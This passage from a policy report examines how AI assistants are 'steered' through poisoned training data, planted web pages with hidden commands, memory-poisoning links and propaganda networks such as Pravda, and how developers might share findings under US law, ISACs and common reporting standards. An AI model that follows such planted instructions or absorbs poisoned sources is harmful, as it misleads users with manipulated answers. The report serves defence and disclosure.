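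An AI centre would be at least as exposed to free-riding, since a handful of large developers would probably supply most of its material. The model by Gordon and colleagues predicts that each would rather receive than contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, addresses this by requiring every member to submit a minimum amount. But a developer could meet such a quota with thousands of ordinary spam domains, which analysts would then have to sort through. Giving credit for the quality of evidence would be better, so that one campaign with a tested effect counts for more than a thousand unchecked addresses.

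Mistakes are also harder to correct than with malware. A list of 1,000 suspect domains that is 95% accurate contains 50 innocent ones. If a security company wrongly blocks a website, visitors see a warning and the owner soon hears about it. If several assistants drop a health blog from their answers because of a confidential list, the owner may notice only that fewer people visit. Members would need a way to remove a domain added by mistake, and preferably a way for its owner to appeal.

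### The law that protects sharing

Companies that share threat information in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA). The Act lets companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. They must first remove personal information, and they can't be sued for sharing in the ways the Act sets out. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), the government must also keep what it receives out of freedom-of-information releases and can't use it in regulatory enforcement.

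Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term and has struggled to renew it. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). Congress restored it that November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it a few days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that these short renewals made it hard for companies to plan. A law approved on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). As of early December, the Act is in force but will expire within days unless Congress extends it.

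A longer renewal has wide support. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked for a ten-year renewal, which is in the House version of the annual defence bill but not the Senate version. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. Paul said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he would support a long renewal if it came with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

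That dispute matters for steering, though it has little to do with malware. A developer that sends the government a list of propaganda websites is reporting speech, and an official who suggests that other developers block those websites comes close to doing what Paul wants to forbid. Paul is angry partly because CISA tried to influence how platforms moderated posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The agency may therefore be wary of reports about the Pravda network, even if it would readily accept one about a hacked dataset.

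It isn't clear how much the Act's protection affects what companies share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act's future was uncertain. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. A new AI centre would not have the contracts and habits that existing groups can rely on.

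### Whether the law covers planted web pages

CISA's playbook explains that the Act protects information about AI only if it qualifies as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, so a developer has to apply definitions written for hacking.

Under the Act, a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes anything the First Amendment protects or that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement. An indicator is information needed to identify or describe such a threat, such as a security flaw, a way to bypass a security control, or a method of tricking a user into helping an attacker. The table applies these definitions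 to the main kinds of steering. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| What the developer shares | Does the Act protect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the hacker who altered its private tuning data | Almost certainly | The hacker broke into the system |
| Links that plant instructions in an assistant's memory | Probably | They trick a user into changing the assistant |
| Web pages containing hidden commands | Probably | They exploit a weakness in how models read text |
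| Halvern's fake laboratory reports | Doubtful | Halvern published them on sites that allowed it to, and the assistant chose to read them |
| Pravda articles | Doubtful | The same problem, and some may count as protected speech |

A developer could argue that the fake reports corrupted the information its assistant processed, and that nobody authorised this. Halvern is also an easier case than Pravda, because false advertising gets much less First Amendment protection than political opinion. But the argument is untested, and a cautious lawyer would not rely on it. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should update them, using distillation as his example. Steering needs the update more than distillation does, at least where it consists only of publishing false or slanted pages.

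Sharing isn't illegal just because it falls outside the Act. A's 30 addresses are already public, and telling B about them reveals no user's conversation. The main risk is that a company on the list sues A, saying A wrongly accused it. A can reduce that risk by describing what each page contains and what A tested, without calling the owner an attacker.

### Antitrust

Private information sharing between rivals can raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, but it doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

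Their statement addressed technical threats. A campaign like Halvern's is a harder case because the natural response is to stop showing a company to customers. If five assistants all drop Halvern the day after a private meeting, Halvern could call that a boycott. The complaint would be stronger if one of the five sold water filters, or sold advertising to a rival filter company. Members can protect themselves by exchanging only facts, such as addresses and test results, and letting each company decide what to block and record its reasons. An ISAC that issued a compulsory blocklist would be taking a much greater risk.

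### What exists for AI

AI security experts want more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. The leaders ranked information and incident sharing second for importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several bodies now do some of this work, but none was set up to address steering.

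| Arrangement | Who takes part | Would it accept a report on Halvern's fake tests? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Any organisation that wishes to | Perhaps, but harm to health is outside its scope | Published in January 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | AI companies, with links to federal agencies | Undecided | Proposed in July 2025, with no known launch date |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members, which are large developers | Yes, since data poisoning is on its list of topics | Members are exchanging findings on distillation |
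| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers and essential services | Only if the tests exposed a software flaw | Launched in July 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | A White House task force | Unclear | Discussing reporting standards |

#### CISA's playbook

The playbook sets out how AI companies can voluntarily report security incidents to CISA and its partners. CISA checks and anonymises the reports, then shares them as their Traffic Light labels allow. A checklist covers whether the report concerns an incident, an attempted attack or only suspicious activity, and how confident the sender is. It also covers the training dataset, the number of users directly affected and any fixes. A developer could use this checklist to report most of its findings on Halvern, including whether they show an attempt or a confirmed effect.

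However, the playbook excludes "AI safety topics", which it describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells organisations to handle those through their own procedures. CISA might therefore accept a report that someone had planted material in an assistant's sources, but the lead in a family's water would fall outside the playbook. The playbook doesn't clearly cover propaganda either.

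#### The AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA official Nick Andersen described a draft plan circulating among agencies, with several options under consideration and no timeline. Andersen said the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they had to create a parallel group. The government does not seem to have launched the centre since.

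According to the article, the centre would warn of threats such as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne instead want an AI-ISAC through which frontier developers and national security agencies can warn each other about attempts to corrupt models. That would suit backdoors planted by a foreign government, but it would work less well for Halvern, because intelligence agencies don't track water filter companies and a centre built around frontier developers would leave out smaller ones.

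#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has gone furthest in practice. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies had begun sharing information through it by April 2026 to detect adversarial distillation. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, but OpenAI later confirmed sharing findings on one distillation campaign with the Forum.

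Direct competitors can therefore exchange threat information when they want to, even with the 2015 Act in doubt. Distillation is an unusually easy topic to start with, because reporting it embarrasses none of them. The Forum's rules also allow members to share findings on data poisoning. There seems to be no public account of members doing so, though they could have done it privately.

#### The White House groups

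In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle under an executive order President Trump signed in June. AI developers, other companies and federal agencies use this clearinghouse to pool reports of software flaws, so that they can avoid duplicating work and fix the most serious flaws first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle has little to offer on steering, because a false web page usually doesn't exploit a software flaw.

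CISA is a partner in Gold Eagle. Critics say it is missing from a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with critical industries without CISA. But the agency might not have had much to contribute. Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios in May that it lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI threats.

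*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories in October to report incidents. On 12 November, according to EconoTimes, it discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule. A standard could settle whether a poisoned dataset counts as an incident, which CISA's playbook and the 2015 Act leave unclear.

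A developer that wants to tell the US government about an attempt to steer its model could go to several agencies, none of which is the obvious choice. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to put CISA in charge of protecting the AI industry. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that any attempt to choose a lead agency would start a turf war.

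#### The EU's call for cooperation

The clearest official request for cooperation on steering came on 15 April 2026, when EU official Chiara Zannini urged AI developers to work together to detect LLM grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*). A new report had found that Russia and China were increasingly using AI in their information manipulation, and that their methods included polluting training data.

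Cooperation would be especially useful against a network like Pravda because each developer sees only part of it. A European developer may notice new Latvian or Polish domains that an American one has missed. The Frontier Model Forum could host the exchange, but European developers outside it would need another way to take part.

### What private sharing leaves undone

Suppose an AI-ISAC exists and works perfectly. Developer A reports Halvern on 4 March, the day it tells the content platforms, and within a week every large assistant has stopped relying on the fake tests. People who ask about water filters after that get better advice. But a family that bought the filter in February is still drinking water with lead in it, because nobody has told them where their assistant's advice came from. Sharing the report among developers can't warn that family. Sharing it with the government might,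 if an agency decided to issue a warning, but the 2015 Act's limits on regulatory use could hinder this, so Developer A should send a separate complaint about Halvern to a consumer protection agency.

A good private exchange weakens the case for publishing technical details. In the earlier example, publishing A's list of 30 addresses averted 18,000 misleading answers from smaller assistants and allowed Halvern to cause 2,000 more. That assumed A had no private way to reach the companies behind those assistants. If 90% of them belonged to an ISAC and got the list that way, publication would avert only 1,800 misleading answers, fewer than the 2,000 it would allow, so A should keep the list private. If only 50% belonged, publication would still avert 9,000, so A should publish.

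Letting them all in creates its own problem. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given list, a group of six has about a 6% chance of a leak:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

With 300 members, the chance rises to about 95%. Halvern's contractor might join too, since a company that steers chatbots can plausibly call itself an AI business. The centre could share the most sensitive findings with a small group and send the rest to everyone, as the Traffic Light labels allow. Small developers would then get the address list but not the trigger for a backdoor.

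Researchers lose the most when private sharing replaces publication. Outsiders could work out why NewsGuard and Alyukov's team reported very different rates of Pravda misinformation because both had published at least some of their methods. If two developers reported similarly different rates within an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), only the other members could notice, and they have their own reasons to prefer the lower figure.

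Developers are more willing to report findings confidentially than publicly. A company may tell five rivals about an embarrassing failure that it would never put on its website. If members had to publish everything they submitted, some would submit less, and there would be fewer early warnings. That is a good reason to keep submissions confidential at first, but not a reason for a developer to submit a finding instead of telling its users. A developer could easily use "we reported it through the appropriate channels" as an excuse for not telling them.

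The labels can also stop a developer from publishing findings it wants to disclose. Once analysts have combined A's 30 addresses with B's 20, A can still publish its own findings, but it needs B's permission to publish the joint estimate of 40 websites. B may refuse or take months to answer. Members could avoid this by stating on each submission when they intend to publish. A's entry of 4 March would then list 31 March, the date of its full report. B would have 27 days to object to specific details, and A could publish the rest on time.

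## Publishing regular public reports

If developers share their findings only in private, researchers and the public have nothing to examine. Developers could also publish transparency reports, which are regular public accounts of what a company detected and how it responded. Social media companies have published such reports on covert influence campaigns since 2017, so AI developers have a long record to learn from.

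### How social media companies started

Before the 2016 US presidential election, platforms generally had no clear rules against covert influence campaigns and no team responsible for stopping them. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) describes how this changed after the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", used fake accounts to influence the election. Facebook's first paper on the campaign, in April 2017, conceded only that its data "does not contradict" the US government's finding that Russia was responsible. Under pressure from Congress, Facebook published the number of accounts and their advertising spending that September. Twitter checked about 450 accounts that Facebook had shared and found that 22 had counterparts on Twitter. Google published its findings the day before a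 congressional hearing.

Some companies also told the affected users. Twitter notified about 1.4 million people who might have interacted with the Russian accounts, and Tumblr emailed its users the names of the fake accounts they had engaged with. The practice soon ended, and by 2021 no major platform routinely notified users. None of the companies explained why, but one of the two authors points out that it is hard to advise such users on what to do next. This is easier with memory poisoning, because users can delete the planted entry.

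The three largest programmes developed differently:

| Company | What it published | What outsiders could check | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, now Meta | Monthly reports from March 2020, with the number of accounts and pages in each network and some sample posts | Selected research groups sometimes saw the pages before Facebook removed them | Continues, about twice a year |
| Twitter, now X | An archive from October 2018 of accounts and posts from campaigns it linked to governments | The posts themselves, with some details disguised unless a researcher asked for the full version | Stalled after October 2022, with one brief announcement in 2026 |
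| Google | Quarterly bulletins from May 2020, with a sentence or two on each campaign | Very little | Continues |

By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65 and Twitter 38.

Meta's reports have become less frequent but longer. According to Meta's list, it moved from monthly to quarterly reports in early 2022, published none between May and December 2025, and one in March 2026. The next came out in August. A typical quarterly edition, Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), covered three new networks, from Benin, Ghana and China, and ended with a list of indicators.

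Google's entries are still very short. In one entry for May, the *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that Google closed 5,090 YouTube channels linked to China, which had posted videos about foreign affairs in Chinese and English. Readers can't tell from the entry what the videos claimed or whether anybody watched them.

### What researchers did with the data

Twitter's archive was the most useful of the three because it contained the posts. *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media* (2024) used Twitter's and Meta's disclosures to map which countries ran campaigns and which they targeted. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) started from accounts that Twitter had removed and looked for live accounts that interacted with or resembled them. A year later, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the accounts the paper identified, or about 31%. Twitter may have suspended some for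 ordinary spam, but the result suggests that outsiders can find parts of a campaign that the company missed.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, published more than 70 analyses of such campaigns between 2019 and 2024. She helped run this work, so she has a stake in its reputation, but the value of some of the findings is clear from the numbers alone. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 times, but 592,333 of those posts (84%) received no likes. DiResta warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", which is the same distinction the evidence ladder makes between an attempt and a changed answer.

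Twitter also changed its attribution of 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela after an independent researcher pointed out an inconsistency. The Stanford group examined campaigns run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, so the data did not embarrass only America's rivals.

Without such disclosures, researchers have less evidence to study. A Russian operation targeted France's 2017 presidential election with methods similar to those used in the 2016 US election, but French lawmakers put less pressure on the platforms, and no platform published detailed data. François and douek note that French researchers preparing for the 2022 election therefore had no public examples from the previous one.

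### Whether exposure stopped the operators

Exposed operators have often come back. The best-documented example is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022. Meta attributed it to the Social Design Agency, the contractor whose leaked plans included reference sites meant to influence chatbots. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the campaign's daily activity on Facebook stopped suddenly in late January 2026. It resumed in March with posts about Hungary's election, and by late May it was targeting France and Germany again. The people behind it had also started several smaller campaigns. Meta concludes that disrupting threats moves them elsewhere but rarely ends them.

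Meta argues that steady pressure still lowers the quality and reach of campaigns. One of the new offshoots had 21 accounts and pages and about 1,300 followers when Meta removed it, which fits that argument. But Meta removes accounts and publicises the campaign at about the same time, so the removals alone could explain the small following. No study seems to have compared operators that a platform exposed with operators it removed without publicity.

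Some operators move elsewhere. A platform representative told Canada's parliament that networks spread out across the internet as enforcement becomes more aggressive (myparliament.ca). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Leaked files obtained by VSquare show that the Social Design Agency carried on despite the sanctions against it, planning further operations that included vandalism. Publishing websites for chatbots to read would be an obvious next step for a company that keeps losing its Facebook accounts, because it can do so without an account with the AI developer. The leaks don't show whether the company turned to such websites for this reason.

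The benefit of disclosure is easier to see when another company acts on it. In its bulletin for the second quarter of 2026, Google credits a lead from Meta for two blocked websites about Hungarian politics, and leads from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, for 17 more. But the Stanford group found accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. A developer that publishes Halvern's addresses would also depend on other developers to act on them.

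### How much depended on staff and politics

Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the midterm data. Twitter had been expanding its Moderation Research Consortium, through which it gave such data to outside researchers. Dang (2023) reported in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that the consortium had accepted about 50 researchers by the time of the purchase and that Twitter had been preparing at least a dozen new datasets. Dang also reported that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left within about three months. By then, two researchers in the consortium said they had received nothing for at least two months. Twitter had promised the EU that it would share such data, but the agreement was voluntary.

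Twitter then ended free academic access to the tool that researchers used to collect about 10 million public posts a month. The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies because of Musk's restrictions on data. On its page about the consortium, X still says it will continue to support the release of datasets.

The researchers came under pressure too. A congressional subcommittee accused academics, technology companies and government agencies of colluding to suppress conservative speech. The accused denied this. A Stanford spokesperson said that lawsuits and congressional investigations "chill freedom of inquiry" (Michigan Public, 2024). The Stanford group has since closed, which DiResta blames on political pressure.

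In 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years. It said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It released little other information. A researcher at Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience.

An AI developer's reports could end just as abruptly if a new owner or chief executive lost interest. But data a company has already released can outlast the programme. Members of Twitter's consortium could still use the old datasets after Twitter stopped providing new ones. A developer should therefore release evidence with its reports and let other organisations keep copies.

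### Criticisms and replies

François and douek's main criticism is that each company decides which campaigns count. Twitter's archive covered only campaigns that Twitter could link to a government. When Facebook and Twitter banned accounts linked to Turning Point USA, a conservative group, Facebook reported them as a covert campaign and Twitter left them out of its archive. Google did not disclose whether it had investigated. A company can also classify a campaign as spam, which adds it to a large total and gives outsiders no details. An AI developer could do the same by recording Halvern's fake laboratory reports as "low-quality pages".

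Companies have some reason to disclose less, because those that disclosed the most received the most criticism. Reporters asked why Facebook and Twitter had not acted sooner against the Turning Point accounts, but did not ask the same about Google, which had disclosed nothing.

The second problem is that large counts are hard to interpret. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* reports that Google closed 18,532 channels. Without knowing how many such channels Google missed, or how many people watched the ones it closed, readers can't tell how well Google did that quarter. A common format set in advance does not guarantee better figures. Companies filed their first two sets of reports under the EU's disinformation code in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes criticism that the data were too incomplete to compare across platforms.

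Third, outsiders could rarely check that the reports were complete. Facebook said its monthly reports covered every network it had removed, but nobody could verify this. Twitter's archive once went about eight months without an update, although the company was still acting against state-backed campaigns.

The companies often defend withholding information by citing users' privacy, which is a fair concern when real people take part in a campaign but a weak one when all of the accounts are fake. Reddit told its users in 2018 that it had stayed quiet so as not to "tip our hand too much" during an investigation. That reason justifies a delay but not permanent silence. Meta says that it removes networks for deceiving people about who they are, whatever their opinions. It also publishes indicators that help other companies find the same operators, but nobody can use them to measure how many people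 a campaign reached on Facebook.

### How AI developers adopted the format

OpenAI's threat reports resemble Meta's, but they describe ChatGPT users instead of Facebook accounts. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a group of users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network. The users generated and translated posts for Rybar's own channels and for accounts on X and Telegram that did not mention Rybar. In June, OpenAI reported on two groups probably based in China. One wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

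OpenAI also rates each campaign on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The scale has six categories, based on how far a campaign spreads across platforms and beyond its own accounts. OpenAI put both June campaigns in Category One, the lowest, because they stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a real audience.

These reports share some of the weaknesses of the older ones. OpenAI chooses the cases, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts it bans. DiResta points out that OpenAI has an interest in the argument about data centres because its business needs them. The second June campaign was also connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data, so OpenAI was partly reporting on an attack on its own reputation. To its credit, OpenAI did not exaggerate what either campaign achieved.

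#### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, covers a case much closer to steering. The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website carried academic articles and a "sovereignty" index that portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI banned "a cluster" of accounts but did not say how many. Their users had written social media posts to promote the site, and had asked ChatGPT in Russian to hide any linguistic clues to where they came from.

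OpenAI's investigators examined 36 articles that the institute's site attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, about migration policy, was taken from the Migration Policy Institute and credited to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone can repeat this check by comparing the articles. OpenAI also said it could not establish how several real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute were connected to the operators in Russia.

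It placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Most posts had few views, but the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta investigated after OpenAI shared information, and removed 24 accounts and pages. Only about 200 accounts followed the Facebook pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts.

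OpenAI does not say whether the institute's pages ever appeared in ChatGPT's answers, though it had good reason to check. OpenAI considered the campaign significant more for the credible-looking institution it had built than for its audience, and an assistant searching for sources could be fooled by the same credentials as a human reader. Meta adds that the operators tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites, which a developer might well trust more than an unknown think tank.

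ChatGPT might have used the Burke Institute's index to answer a user who asked it to rank countries by sovereignty, since few other organisations publish one. A user who asked about migration policy might have received accurate information from the copied article, with a link to the institute as its source. Even though it was accurate, that answer would lend authority to a front for Russian propaganda. OpenAI does not suggest that the operators were trying to reach chatbots, but the pages could have influenced answers anyway. OpenAI could check by searching ChatGPT's logs for the institute's web address, starting from February 2025, when it was registered.

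The Breakout Scale measures how a campaign spreads in public, so it wouldn't capture influence through AI assistants, which answer each person privately. A Pravda site with 955 visitors a month would appear to have failed on this scale even if an assistant repeated its claims every day.

#### What the reports contain about steering

| Report | What it mostly covers | What it contains about training data or an assistant's answers |
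|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two groups of ChatGPT users linked to China | Nothing |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Promoters of the Burke Institute | Nothing |
| Meta, December 2025 | Networks on Facebook and Instagram | Steps to block the Pravda network's domains |
| Meta, August 2026 | Networks on Facebook and Instagram, scams and spyware | Filters that keep known influence operations out of training data |
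| Google, second quarter of 2026 | YouTube channels and websites | Nothing in the entries for April and May |

Meta comes closest to reporting on steering. In its December report, Meta (2025) said it was taking steps to block sites that break its rules from both its training data and the pages its models retrieve. These included the domains of Portal Kombat, the French government's name for the Pravda network. Meta reasoned that developers could absorb a propaganda site by accident, whether or not its owners were targeting AI, and the same reasoning applies equally well to the Burke Institute. But Meta doesn't say in this passage how many of these sites' pages it had already collected or whether they had changed any answers, so readers can't tell how well the defence works.

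In May, Google blocked 22 domains linked to China from Google News and from Discover, its feed of suggested articles. Google didn't state in its bulletin entry whether Gemini or the AI summaries in its search results could still use those sites. It could add a sentence to each entry with that information.

Of these reports, only Microsoft's February report on memory prompts was entirely about an attempt to steer assistants. Like the others, it did not measure whether the assistants' answers changed.

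### Which numbers to publish

X's announcement shows how a count can mislead. Only one in a thousand of the accounts it found had posted about AI and energy, but politicians were soon talking as though 200,000 Chinese accounts had created American opposition to data centres. The total number of attempts that a developer has blocked would be just as easy to misuse. Suppose a developer knew everything about two periods of Halvern's campaign:

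| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pages that Halvern published | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pages that the developer blocked | 900 | 9,500 |
| Pages that got through | 100 | 500 |
| Answers about water filters that changed | 3% | 1% |

The number of blocked pages rose tenfold, and a headline reporting this could be taken as a success for the filter or as a sign of growing danger. The share of pages blocked rose from 90% to 95%, yet five times as many pages got through. Only the last row shows that users were nevertheless better off in the autumn, perhaps because the assistant had become better at choosing among sources. A real developer could measure only the second and last rows, because it can't count pages it never noticed.

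To estimate the share of answers affected, a developer can ask the model a fixed set of test questions or examine a random sample of the questions people asked it.

A developer that uses test questions might publish a result like this: "On 2 March 2027, we asked 100 questions about water filters 20 times each. The assistant recommended Halvern in 12% of answers, and in 9% when we removed the fake pages." The pages added three percentage points. The date matters because search results can change within a day. The wording of the questions matters even more, as the audits of the Pravda network showed, so the developer should publish the questions along with the model version and the language. But it could then fix the assistant's answers to only those questions. To avoid this, it could publish half of the questions and give the rest to outside researchers, who would repeat the test.

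A test can't show how many people received a bad answer, because the developer chose the questions. For that, it needs a random sample of real ones. If it examines 2,000 real answers about water filters and finds that Halvern's pages changed 20 of them, its estimate is 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.6% to 1.5%. If it finds none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.15%:

3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0015

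This is a standard rule of thumb for a sample with no cases in it. If people ask a million questions about water filters in a month, up to 1,500 of the answers could still have been affected. A report of no affected answers is therefore not very informative unless it gives the sample size.

The developer also has to choose the denominator for the rates it reports. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta estimated that about one in ten of the posts and other items it removed had been removed by mistake, and that these mistakes made up fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. The second figure sounds much better, but somebody whose post was removed needs the first. Likewise, if one question in 100,000 is about water filters, a campaign that changes 1% of the answers to those questions changes only one in ten million of the assistant's answers overall. The developer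 should publish the 1%, because the people at risk are those who ask about water filters.

Even a well-chosen rate can change because the way it is measured has changed. Meta reported that bullying on Facebook and nudity on Facebook and Instagram had become more common in one quarter, but largely attributed this to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. A developer that improves its method for recognising steered answers will probably find more of them. It should then apply the new method to the previous period's sample too, so that readers can see how much of the increase is real.

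If a report lists no campaigns, readers can't tell whether the developer found none or decided not to publish them. François and douek suggest asking which campaigns a company has not disclosed, and why. A developer could answer in each report by saying how many confirmed campaigns it has withheld and the reason for each, such as an unfinished investigation.

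## Writing a common standard and applying it to one campaign

Developers that report honestly may still choose different measures. If one counts blocked pages, another counts campaigns and a third gives the share of answers affected, nobody can tell which assistant is doing better. A common standard would specify what developers report, to whom and by when. The forms already used to report AI failures, cyberattacks and software flaws include parts of such a standard.

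### What existing formats leave out

A useful poisoning report needs three facts beyond the attempt itself: how much of the material the developer took in (intake), how it affected the model's answers (measured effect), and how much is still there after the clean-up (remaining contamination). Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems under nearly thirty headings, such as severity, affected groups and steps to reproduce. None covers intake or remaining contamination, and the closest to measured effect is how widespread or frequent a problem is.

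#### The OECD framework

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a form that any government could adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists its 29 fields. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, supporting material, who is reporting, how the AI system was involved, severity, and type of harm.

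The framework defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm, and a hazard as one that plausibly could. A developer that found planted pages with no known effect could report a hazard, but it would still have to pick a type of harm. The only field for training data is an optional tick box with a short answer. A developer could write "310 pages" there, but free text is hard to compare or add up. Another field measures harm in deaths, injuries, money or people affected, but no field records how many answers changed.

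Making the missing fields optional probably wouldn't be enough. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all records in the AI Incident Database have basic details such as a title and date, but contributors fill in the optional classifications, such as type of harm and the attacker's intent, much less consistently.

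#### MITRE's codes and incident-sharing scheme

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Each technique has a code, so companies can recognise the same method under different names. Training data poisoning is AML.T0020 (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Memory poisoning comes under AML.T0080, whose definition in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes instructions or preferences saved in memory. Microsoft attached ATLAS codes to its memory prompts, according to Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned*. Anthropic did something similar for misuse, matching the activity of 832 accounts to MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

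Fake websites are harder to classify. AML.T0099 covers false information that an AI agent's tools retrieve. However, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes an attacker who places that information "on a victim's system", and these operators publish it on their own sites.

The codes also identify an attack's methods but not whether it worked. MITRE gives training data poisoning its highest maturity label, "Realized". MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, so a campaign that failed would carry the same label as one that worked. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a report should also give the ATLAS version. The July 2026 version, for example, added a code for publishing poisoned datasets.

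MITRE's separate incident-sharing scheme, launched in September 2024, comes closer to a full report. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that it records the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. It uses a format that security tools can already read. MITRE accepts reports from anyone and considers each reporter's organisation for membership of the group that receives the data.

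MITRE anonymises the reports, and it told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024) that it had deliberately limited the number of compulsory fields. Even so, the version that Longpre and colleagues examined in July 2025 had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Of the other 11 systems, only CISA's had more compulsory fields. MITRE's scheme could carry private notices to other developers, but it had no route to public disclosure.

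#### Catalogues of software flaws

The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning concerns. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues for extending CVE to AI. It points out that CVE covers weaknesses in products but not malicious components, such as poisoned datasets and backdoored models.

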